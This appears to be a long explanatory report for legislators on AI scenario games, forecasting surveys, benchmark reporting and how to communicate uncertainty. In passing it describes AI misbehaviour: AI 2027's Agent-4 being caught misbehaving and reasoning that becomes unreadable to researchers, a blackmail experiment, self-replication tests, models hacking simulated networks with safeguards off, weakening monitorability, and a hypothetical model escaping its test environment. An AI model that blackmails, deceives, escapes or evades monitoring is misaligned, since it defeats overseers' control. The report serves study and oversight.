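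Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices together, sometimes by rolling dice. By the end, one or more teams may be ready to deploy an AI system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

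Across the games, governments repeatedly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. A score for global stability started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the system jointly, somebody usually cheated. No team delayed the most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

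The last result is surprising because many of the players already worried about AI, but it may partly reflect the game format. A team that waits at the end of an afternoon gives up its chance to win, while a real company would still exist the next day. The finding about slow governments is weaker still, because the designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Three of the designers also ran the games and wrote up the lessons, and they had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

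The games are also limited by who played them. Players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, university courses and similar groups. The published list includes no government body, although it labels three groups only as "other". Players tended to portray China as more careful and predictable than the United States. Since about half the games took place in Britain and none in China, this portrayal is better evidence of what Western AI enthusiasts think of China than of what China would do.

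RAND's games involve officials, and *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of sessions. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. RAND gives them a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign that more advanced AI is coming. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group works out what the crisis means and recommends a response.

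RAND publishes reports on its AI tabletop exercises under the title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) wrote the first, on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten exercises about a pandemic that begins when somebody accidentally releases a virus designed by AI. The 119 participants included senior officials. Rich Girven, who works on the games, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and treats the discussions and "moments of hesitation" as data on how people reason about AI. A game can therefore be useful even if its crisis never happens, for example if it reveals that nobody in the room knows who has authority to shut down a data centre.

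### Writing about a mind that nobody can follow

Scenario writers cannot write out the reasoning of an AI system that is beyond human understanding, just as a club chess player cannot write down a champion's next twenty moves. If writers could set out the system's reasoning and readers could follow it, the system would not be beyond human understanding.

*AI 2027* partly avoids this problem by explaining how people lose the ability to read the system's thoughts. Its early models reason in written English. Each word or piece of a word comes from a list of about 100,000, so it carries at most about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). In March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain instead lets its model pass thousands of internal numbers back to itself, which could carry over a thousand times more information. The model thinks better, but researchers can no longer read its reasoning and have to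 ask it for a summary or try to interpret the numbers. A legislator can understand this change without understanding any of the model's thoughts. *AI 2027* adds that if AI systems still reason in mostly honest English when they take over AI research, the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

In the scenario, humans need several days to check one day of the model's work. Researchers propose an idea and learn that the AI systems tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. They go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress.

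The passages of AI 2027 most useful to a government describe what officials see and when they have to decide. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its latest model to the National Security Council. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the company, and the President puts off any major action. In August he asks whether the AI systems are entirely on America's side. The company assures him that they are fully obedient, and he has little evidence beyond its word. A real committee could ask who outside the company could answer the President's question, and how long it would take to train them.

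Games don't have to represent how an AI system thinks. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll decides whether the final AI system is safe. In Robot Insurgency, the players have to respond to the attack whether or not anyone knows why the agents launched it.

*AI 2027* is less careful when it describes Agent-4's motives. It compares the model to a chief executive who treats regulations as an annoying constraint, though it labels this as speculation. In one branch, the company catches Agent-4 misbehaving and cuts off its shared memory. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked why such a capable system would not have seen this coming and fought back. Kokotajlo replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the company might have made the decision where Agent-4 could not see it.

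Those answers are possible, but any story in which people outwit a superior AI faces Dai's objection, because the AI has to miss something that the author noticed. But if the AI always wins, the author can explain away any gap in the plot by saying that the AI was clever enough to find a way, and nobody can disprove this.

### Why detail is persuasive

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

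0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A scenario with five steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it, has about a 33 percent chance of coming true. With ten such steps, the chance drops to about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step likely may not notice that the whole scenario is unlikely.

The same calculation works if the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of another. If the steps are linked and the author judged each one separately, the chance of the whole story could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent. It would be 80 percent if the steps always happened together, and zero if exactly one step always failed, since five 20 percent chances of failure add up to 100 percent. An author who gives probabilities for the steps should therefore say whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

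Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it feel more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely, because it can only happen if the first does. But the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second, because the invasion gave people a reason to imagine the break in relations.

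Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, tested scenarios more directly in experiments he describes in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts gave probabilities for the possible futures of countries such as Canada, which at the time might have lost Quebec. They then worked through detailed scenarios for each outcome and estimated again. They raised their estimates for so many incompatible futures that the total went well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually Tetlock's better forecasters, were more susceptible to this effect than stubborn ones because they could imagine almost any of the scenarios happening.

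None of these experiments was about AI, but their results probably apply to it too. A facilitator could check by asking players, before and after a game, for the probability of every possible outcome, including the dull ones. If the total rises to 130 percent after the game, the game has made the players worse at forecasting, even if it has taught them other things.

### How people read AI 2027

*AI 2027* had almost a million visitors within weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the story. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When asked whether the government would pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. No official appears to have said publicly that the story changed a decision.

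Many readers took the year in the title as the date when the authors expected superhuman AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, introduced a podcast about the story by praising its "bold predictions" and inviting listeners to "peer just two years into the future". In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. (They have also changed their dates since publication.)

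The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be years earlier than the date by which it will probably have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but there is an 80 percent chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and the chance that it has arrived doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. A reader who sees "2027" on the cover can't be expected to guess this, and a note published seven months later won't reach most of those who misunderstood.

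Part of the gap between the two dates comes from events that the scenario leaves out. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. An author writing the likeliest course of events leaves out each one because it probably won't happen. But if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so a scenario built entirely from likely choices can still be unlikely as a whole.

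Critics also challenged the technical forecasts behind the story. Peter Johnson objected to an assumption that time horizons would double faster and faster. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The horizon would become infinite after five years, however short it was at the start. Johnson complained that under this assumption, even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said it relied more on a separate forecast, which depended much less on the assumption.

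Steve Newman questioned whether AI could do about a century of research in roughly a year. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job left at its old speed limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI made 95 percent of the research a thousand times faster and left the other 5 percent unchanged, the century of work would still take more than five years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI better than people at every research task would leave no slow human part. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck, but thought that better-chosen experiments might make up for much of the shortage.

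This disagreement is much easier to investigate than whether AI is "God-like", because researchers can measure how much more an excellent scientist gets out of the same computers than an average one. The detail also led to at least one bet, in which Diego Basch staked $100 against the authors that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

### Attaching numbers to a scenario

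Forecasters can assume that a scenario happens and estimate its consequences without deciding whether it will. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports such estimates from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The participants read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person up to five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. Because all three describe only what AI can do, people can forecast its effects even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

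The table shows each group's median forecasts, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The participation rate, which is the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 percent at the time of the survey.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49: overall | Yearly growth, 2045–49: rapid | Participation in 2050: overall | Participation in 2050: rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
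| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median forecast among economists and AI experts together was about 4 percent annual economic growth under rapid AI progress. America grew at about that rate between 1951 and 1973, so these experts expected a boom but not an unprecedented one. The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts were, since the economists' typical range for growth ran from 1 to 7 percent.

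Participation would fall even if AI had little effect, because the population is ageing. Economists expected it to drop by 2.8 points by 2050 under slow AI progress and by 7 points under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 points, or around 10 million people, to AI. They describe this as "roughly half" of the fall, though it is 60 percent. The 55 percent figure also depends on how the researchers weighted the economists' answers. It was 58 percent before they adjusted for experience and continent to match the people they had invited.

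A committee can use these forecasts even if its members disagree about how fast AI will improve. A member who puts the chance of rapid progress at 5 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can both ask whether the pension system would cope with 55 percent participation. The survey also covered specific policies, including a government job guarantee. The median economist thought it would raise participation in 2030 by two percentage points under rapid progress, but only 14 percent of economists supported it.

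### When a share of votes became a probability

Researchers also want to know how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put almost the same three scenarios to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute then reported that the average expert thought there was a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, a small change in wording that turned a forecast of the panel members' choices into a probability of the scenario itself.

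Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that an expected share is different from a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election. Bouchard also described a volcano with about a 50 percent chance of erupting by 2050. The share of volcanologists who say in 2050 that it has erupted will be close to either zero or 100 percent.

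Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

She might therefore answer 24 percent, or she might answer 10 percent because that is the most likely result. A colleague who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks that 24 percent of the panel will exaggerate whatever happens, would also answer 24 percent. Nobody can infer from the answers what the experts believed about AI.

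The institute corrected its report within about two weeks of this objection. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, had defended asking about the panel because it gives researchers a result they can score, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask the question, but researchers need to report the answer as a forecast of the panel's votes.

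Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, which is closer to what readers want. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. These are probabilities about the result of a vote, but parts of the paper describe them as the chances that the world will end up in each scenario. The survey also told participants how the earlier panel had answered, which may have influenced them.

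Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Murphy replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. A legislator who hears "39 percent chance of slow progress" should ask to see the scenario's description, because it probably describes progress she wouldn't call slow.

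### Whether exercises change decisions

There is almost no controlled evidence that scenario exercises change what governments decide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the lessons that facilitators drew from Intelligence Rising. They mention evaluations of the game's effect on players, but leave the results to a later publication. RAND's reports record what participants discussed and recommended during the game, but someone may recommend an emergency plan there and never mention it again at work.

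The most famous success story is that of the oil company Shell, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite. Shell used scenarios before the 1973 oil crisis and came through it much better than its competitors. But Shell was one company, and it may have done well for other reasons. Firms whose scenarios misled them are also less likely to become famous for using them.

A government could run a proper test of these games fairly cheaply. It could take 200 officials who deal with AI, choose half at random to play a game, and give the others a written briefing on the same crisis that takes as long to study as the game takes to play. Six months later, researchers who didn't know which officials had played could count how many in each group had drafted an emergency plan, asked for money for testing, or settled who has the authority to shut a system down. The comparison with a briefing matters because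 a game takes an afternoon of senior officials' time, and a few well-written pages might work as well.

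## Results of tests on existing systems

A written briefing can also tell officials what an AI system has done in a test. An accurate result can still mislead people if they aren't told how the testers got it. When Jack Clark told the House committee about the blackmail experiment, the members could have asked how many times Anthropic had run it and what other choices the model had.

### What a result has to state

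When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the age of AGI had begun, citing a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, ran the model with OpenAI's software, where it scored 99.9 percent, and with the foundation's own, where it scored 62.7 percent. R&D World explains that OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are correct, but someone who hears only one can't tell how much the software contributed to it.

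The date of a test result also matters. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, every leading model it tested scored below 1 percent, so an official who still relies on that result would have a badly outdated idea of what AI can do.

A claim that an AI system is "better than experts" means little without details of which experts and what they had to work with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, has an unusually careful human comparison. Its organisers recruited 24 researchers with experience of the problems and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. On each task, at least two of them worked with the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant. AI systems are compared with the best human attempt at each task, so a system that falls short may still be better than a typical expert.

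The table shows what a report of a test should include, using a physics test that Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe in *TheoPhysEval*.

| Part | What can go wrong without it | In the physics test |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | People assume that every AI model can do the same, or quote a score that newer models have passed | GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's Codex software at its highest reasoning setting; published in October 2026 |
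| Task | "Good at physics" could mean homework or discoveries | 50 unpublished research calculations with answers that are hard to guess |
| Human comparison | Nobody knows whether the score is impressive | An estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem |
| Conditions | Officials expect the same result from a product with different tools or limits | Web search and computer scripts, no hints, and eight hours for most problems |
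| Number of trials | A lucky run looks like reliable skill | One attempt at each problem |
| What it does not show | People apply the result to other kinds of work | Whether the reasoning was sound, or whether the model could find a problem worth solving |

### When the experts were wrong

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 calculations right, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Without internet access it got 46. The physicists who supplied the problems took some from their own research notes and adapted others from published papers. One adapted problem concerns a kind of black hole in four dimensions, while the original paper works in five. A physicist who helped write that paper took about a day to redo the calculation, and other experts would have needed several days.

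Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once the physicists had corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

This is evidence both for and against the claim that people cannot check AI's results. Specialists made mistakes in their own fields, so comparing an AI's answer with an expert's isn't a reliable check by itself. But the specialists found their mistakes once the disagreement showed them where to look. It is more worrying when the expert and the model make the same mistake, because then nobody has a reason to look again. Also, if testers re-examine only the model's apparent failures, its score can only go up. A witness should say that the model got 49 out of 50 after the experts corrected some of their own answers.

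If these problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's success rate would run from about 90 to 99.6 percent. The success rate of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which got 46 right, falls inside that range, so one run is weak evidence that Astra is better at physics.

Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), which describes another physics test, points out that matching numbers don't establish that the argument behind them is valid, since two errors can cancel out. The result is therefore about whether people can confirm an answer, and it doesn't show whether a physicist could follow how Astra reached it.

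### Teaching grandmasters

It matters less that people can't follow an AI's reasoning at first if experts can learn the idea behind it later. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether experts could learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person.

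The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept only those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. Then they chose chess positions to illustrate each pattern.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and the other just below. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four ideas. Next they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would have played, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which work out to these numbers of puzzles:

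| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | about 17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 points |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, or from 25 to 46 percent.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the first bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked.

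The study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. One lesson taught the idea of improving the position of the pieces instead of winning back a lost pawn, and a grandmaster who had found the right move beforehand missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. However, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

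If the gains are real, people can learn at least something from a machine that surpasses them. The gains don't show what share of its knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues picked ideas that seemed teachable. Estimating that share would require picking AlphaZero's ideas at random. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world, and a government may not have anyone equally good at the work it wants an AI to do. But the grandmasters only saw lists of moves, and they might have learned more from a course with a teacher.

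### Research proposals and coffee mugs

Chandra and colleagues warn against concluding from the physics test that AI is now better than experts at research in general, which a committee might do if it hears only about that test. They report from experience, not measurement, that AI systems asked to suggest new problems tend to focus on details that physicists find uninteresting.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something similar in AI safety research. It asked AI models which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on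 general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The human figure of 77 percent is for relatively clear cases. Researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues then had them talk through their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, and kept only cases where the researchers felt strongly confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

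A model could also get a low score by having better judgement than the researchers, because the test measures agreement with them and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which ideas worked. This seems unlikely for models that score near chance, but it will become a serious problem as AI improves. In the physics test, a calculation could show that the expert was wrong, but where expert opinion is the only standard, testers can't easily distinguish a model that has surpassed the experts from one that is bad at the task.

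AI models can also fail at tasks that are easy for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked them questions such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. But when each question was asked four times, they got every answer in a family right for an average of only 86 percent of families.

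Small error rates add up when a system has to be right every time. If a model is right 97.8 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try and passed 92.4 percent of the families. It would have passed only 70 percent if its errors had been independent, but it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and was almost always right on the rest. Other models were more erratic. This makes them harder to use safely, because an official can plan around a model that always fails at the same thing more easily than one that fails now and then on the same question.

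The results also bear on whether people can predict what a model will do. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes on a family of four questions, it usually got three of them right every time and had trouble with only one. Someone who had watched it answer those three would have had little reason to expect it to fail on the fourth. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three variants.

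People got only 90.8 percent of the original questions right, working without tools and usually taking about a minute. Kelly and colleagues asked each person each question only once and never gave them the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent. The results therefore don't establish that AI is worse than people at simple tasks. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong and that at least three out of four people had got right. This makes the exam good at finding weaknesses, but its scores aren't a fair estimate of how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

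### How a government institute words its findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 leading AI systems by late 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the results for readers who don't work in AI, including ministers. The government published a short guide to it, the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, on 18 December 2025.

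The best passages tie a score to something a minister can picture, such as the skill of an apprentice. AISI found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9 percent in late 2023. AISI ran each task ten times for each model unless it notes otherwise, and it tells readers not to make too much of small differences.

AISI also puts its most alarming result and a caveat together in its summary, so a minister who reads no further will see both. Success on tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but there was no evidence yet of models trying to do this spontaneously. AISI later explains that the tasks were simplified and that models would be unlikely to succeed in the real world.

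Other passages are less careful:

- The summary says that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". What doubled was the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete. A success rate of 60 percent can't double.
- AISI writes that models are "up to 90% better than human experts" at solving problems with laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44 percent, so the best models must have scored about 83. It would be clearer to give the two scores.
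- "Apprentice-level" means less than a year of experience in the summary and one to three years in the glossary.
- AISI says its report "should not be read as a forecast", but the introduction calls it "plausible" that the trend may lead to AGI in the coming years. That is a forecast, and "plausible" gives no idea of how likely AISI thinks it is.

AISI also leaves out the names of models and companies. This may help it keep the companies' cooperation, but a committee then can't ask a particular company to explain its result.

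The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, left out some of the report's caution. It promised data on "precisely what the most advanced AI systems can actually do", but the Institute warns in the report's appendix that results from controlled tests may not hold in the real world and may underestimate the most that models can do. The release also highlighted a 40-fold improvement in safeguards "between model generations". In the report, that figure comes from just two systems, released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to get around the safety rules of one and more than seven hours for the other. The release did mention that every system was still vulnerable and that protection varied between companies.

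The release also states that AISI's report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government described its own actions, such as funding research and working with the companies on safeguards, in the factsheet instead. This separation is sensible because a minister who dislikes a policy can reject it without disputing the measurements.

Test results go out of date quickly. AISI's report says that models "still struggle" with realistic hacking challenges that require several steps. By April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in December both models broke into a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI had switched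 off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show how the public versions behave. The short abstract mentions this, so a minister who reads nothing else will still see the most important condition. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), from the same month, reports that some of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are getting weaker.

It is unclear how much such conditions influence readers. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, and Friedman and colleagues did not test this; they were about headlines, dates and probabilities. Focus groups that heard about a real incident were reacting to an event, not a measurement. Researchers could give one group of legislative staff the 99.9 percent score alone and another group both ARC-AGI-3 scores with the reason for the difference. They could then ask each group how well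 the model would do at a task it had never seen, to find out whether the explanation changed their answers.

### From today's system to a future one

A test result shows what one system did. A claim about later systems also needs a trend, and an argument for why the trend will continue and what it implies. Finding a trend requires giving the same test to successive models, but *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* points out that researchers never repeat some important safety studies on the newest models. Tests can also leak. Chandra and colleagues put their physics problems online and expect some solutions to appear, so a future model may do better partly because it has seen the answers. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private to reduce this risk.

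Here is an argument that a witness could have built from AISI's 2025 report:

1. **Result.** In mid-2025, the best models succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that would take an expert about an hour.
2. **Trend.** The length of these tasks had been doubling about every eight months.
3. **Projection.** If the trend continues, the length will double 3.75 times in the 30 months to the end of 2027. Since 2^3.75 is about 13, models will then succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about 13 hours.
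4. **Link to understanding (the weakest link).** A reviewer needs about as long to understand a finished piece of work as an expert would need to do it.
5. **Conclusion.** By the end of 2027, AI systems will often do hacking work that a reviewer can't follow within an eight-hour working day.

The projection in step 3 is a guess, as any extension of a time horizon is, but so far it looks too low. GPT-5.5 completed the 20-hour simulated attack in April 2026, when the trend implied tasks of two or three hours. One attack isn't comparable to a 50 percent success rate across many tasks, but it gives no reason to think that progress has slowed. If the projection is too low, the conclusion could come true sooner.

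Step 4 has almost no evidence behind it, because AISI measured how long people take to do the work, not how long they take to understand it. A reviewer may be able to follow a 13-hour attack in 20 minutes if most of those hours would have gone on dead ends. The grandmaster understood AlphaZero's bishop move soon after seeing it. But understanding can also take much longer than checking, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If reviewers typically need a tenth of the time an expert would need to do the work, the one-day limit corresponds to an 80-hour task. On the same trend, models wouldn't reach that until late 2029, about two years later than the witness told the committee.

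More hacking tests would not fix this. AISI could instead measure how long security engineers need to study the record of an AI model's attack before they can predict which changes to the attacked network would have stopped it.

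## Admitting what is unknown and recovering from a wrong forecast

Nobody has yet measured how long engineers need to follow an AI model's work, so a witness who is asked has to admit that she doesn't know. Many scientists fear that such admissions make them look incompetent. Experiments on other subjects suggest that some admissions do reduce trust in the speaker, while others barely affect it or even increase it.

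### Sea levels and storm surges

A speaker's uncertainty is bounded if she can give limits to it, such as a best case and a worst case, and unbounded if she has to admit that nobody can say how large an effect might be. Lauren Howe, Bo MacInnis, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested both kinds of admission in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019). Their experiment was about the climate, but it is probably the closest to a test of how people respond when told that something may exceed human understanding.

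In one experiment, a representative sample of 1,174 American adults read a forecast of sea-level rise over the next hundred years. Everyone saw the most likely figure, about 4 feet. One randomly chosen group saw only that figure, another also saw a worst case, and a third also saw both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the participants then read a warning that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways".

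According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read the best and worst cases than among those who read only the most likely figure. A worst case without a best case didn't bring this gain. The share was 4.9 points lower among people who read about unpredictable storm surges than among those who read the plain forecast. The pattern held across education levels and political parties.

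The drop of 4.9 points may be due to chance. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had just under 200 people, and chance alone fairly often produces a 5-point gap between groups that small. It is safer to conclude only that the storm-surge sentence cancelled the benefit of giving limits, not that it left scientists worse off than if they had admitted nothing. Even the gain of 7.9 points is worth testing again in a larger sample.

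Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has predictable bounds, without overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. A climate scientist can leave out storm surges and still forecast 4 feet of sea-level rise. But a witness can't leave out unpredictability if her warning is that people won't be able to foresee an AI system's actions.

Climate scientists can also work out a best and a worst case from physical models and tide records, but an AI researcher may have nothing similar. If she invented limits to win the same trust, she would mislead the committee, and she would look worse later if the truth fell outside them. The experiment also measured trust right after people had read a few sentences, so it can't show whether legislators who trust a scientist more will act differently.

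A witness can usually put limits on part of what she doesn't know. Here is an invented example:

> We don't know how the next model would try to get out of its test environment. In our 200 trials with the current model, reviewers noticed between 70 and 85 percent of its attempts. Nobody has run those trials on the next model, and they would take three months.

The first sentence still leaves the uncertainty unbounded, but the committee also learns what people have measured, which measurement is missing and how long it would take to get. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding this information keeps an audience's trust, though researchers could do so fairly easily by repeating Howe's experiment with statements about AI instead of sea-level rise.

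### Ranges and vague admissions

Howe's participants read the limits in numbers but the unpredictability in words, and the words may have caused some of the damage. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numbers and words directly. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

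In the first experiment, people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. For example, those who read about unemployment learned that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some of them also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust across all three topics, on a seven-point scale.

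| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 (could be chance) | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In the later online experiments, the vague statement again lowered trust in the number, but it no longer clearly lowered trust in the source. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number about a quarter as much, on average, as the vague statement did, and it had practically no effect on trust in the source. Doubling the width of the range made little difference.

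Some writers signal uncertainty only with a word like "estimated". In the online experiments, this didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice that the word meant the number was uncertain. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", did notice the uncertainty, and they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

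One of the online experiments was about migration, which divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but giving a range affected them the same way it affected everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for a witness facing a divided committee.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested how 10,519 people responded to ranges around COVID-19 statistics. The ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers, but they didn't affect trust in the source.

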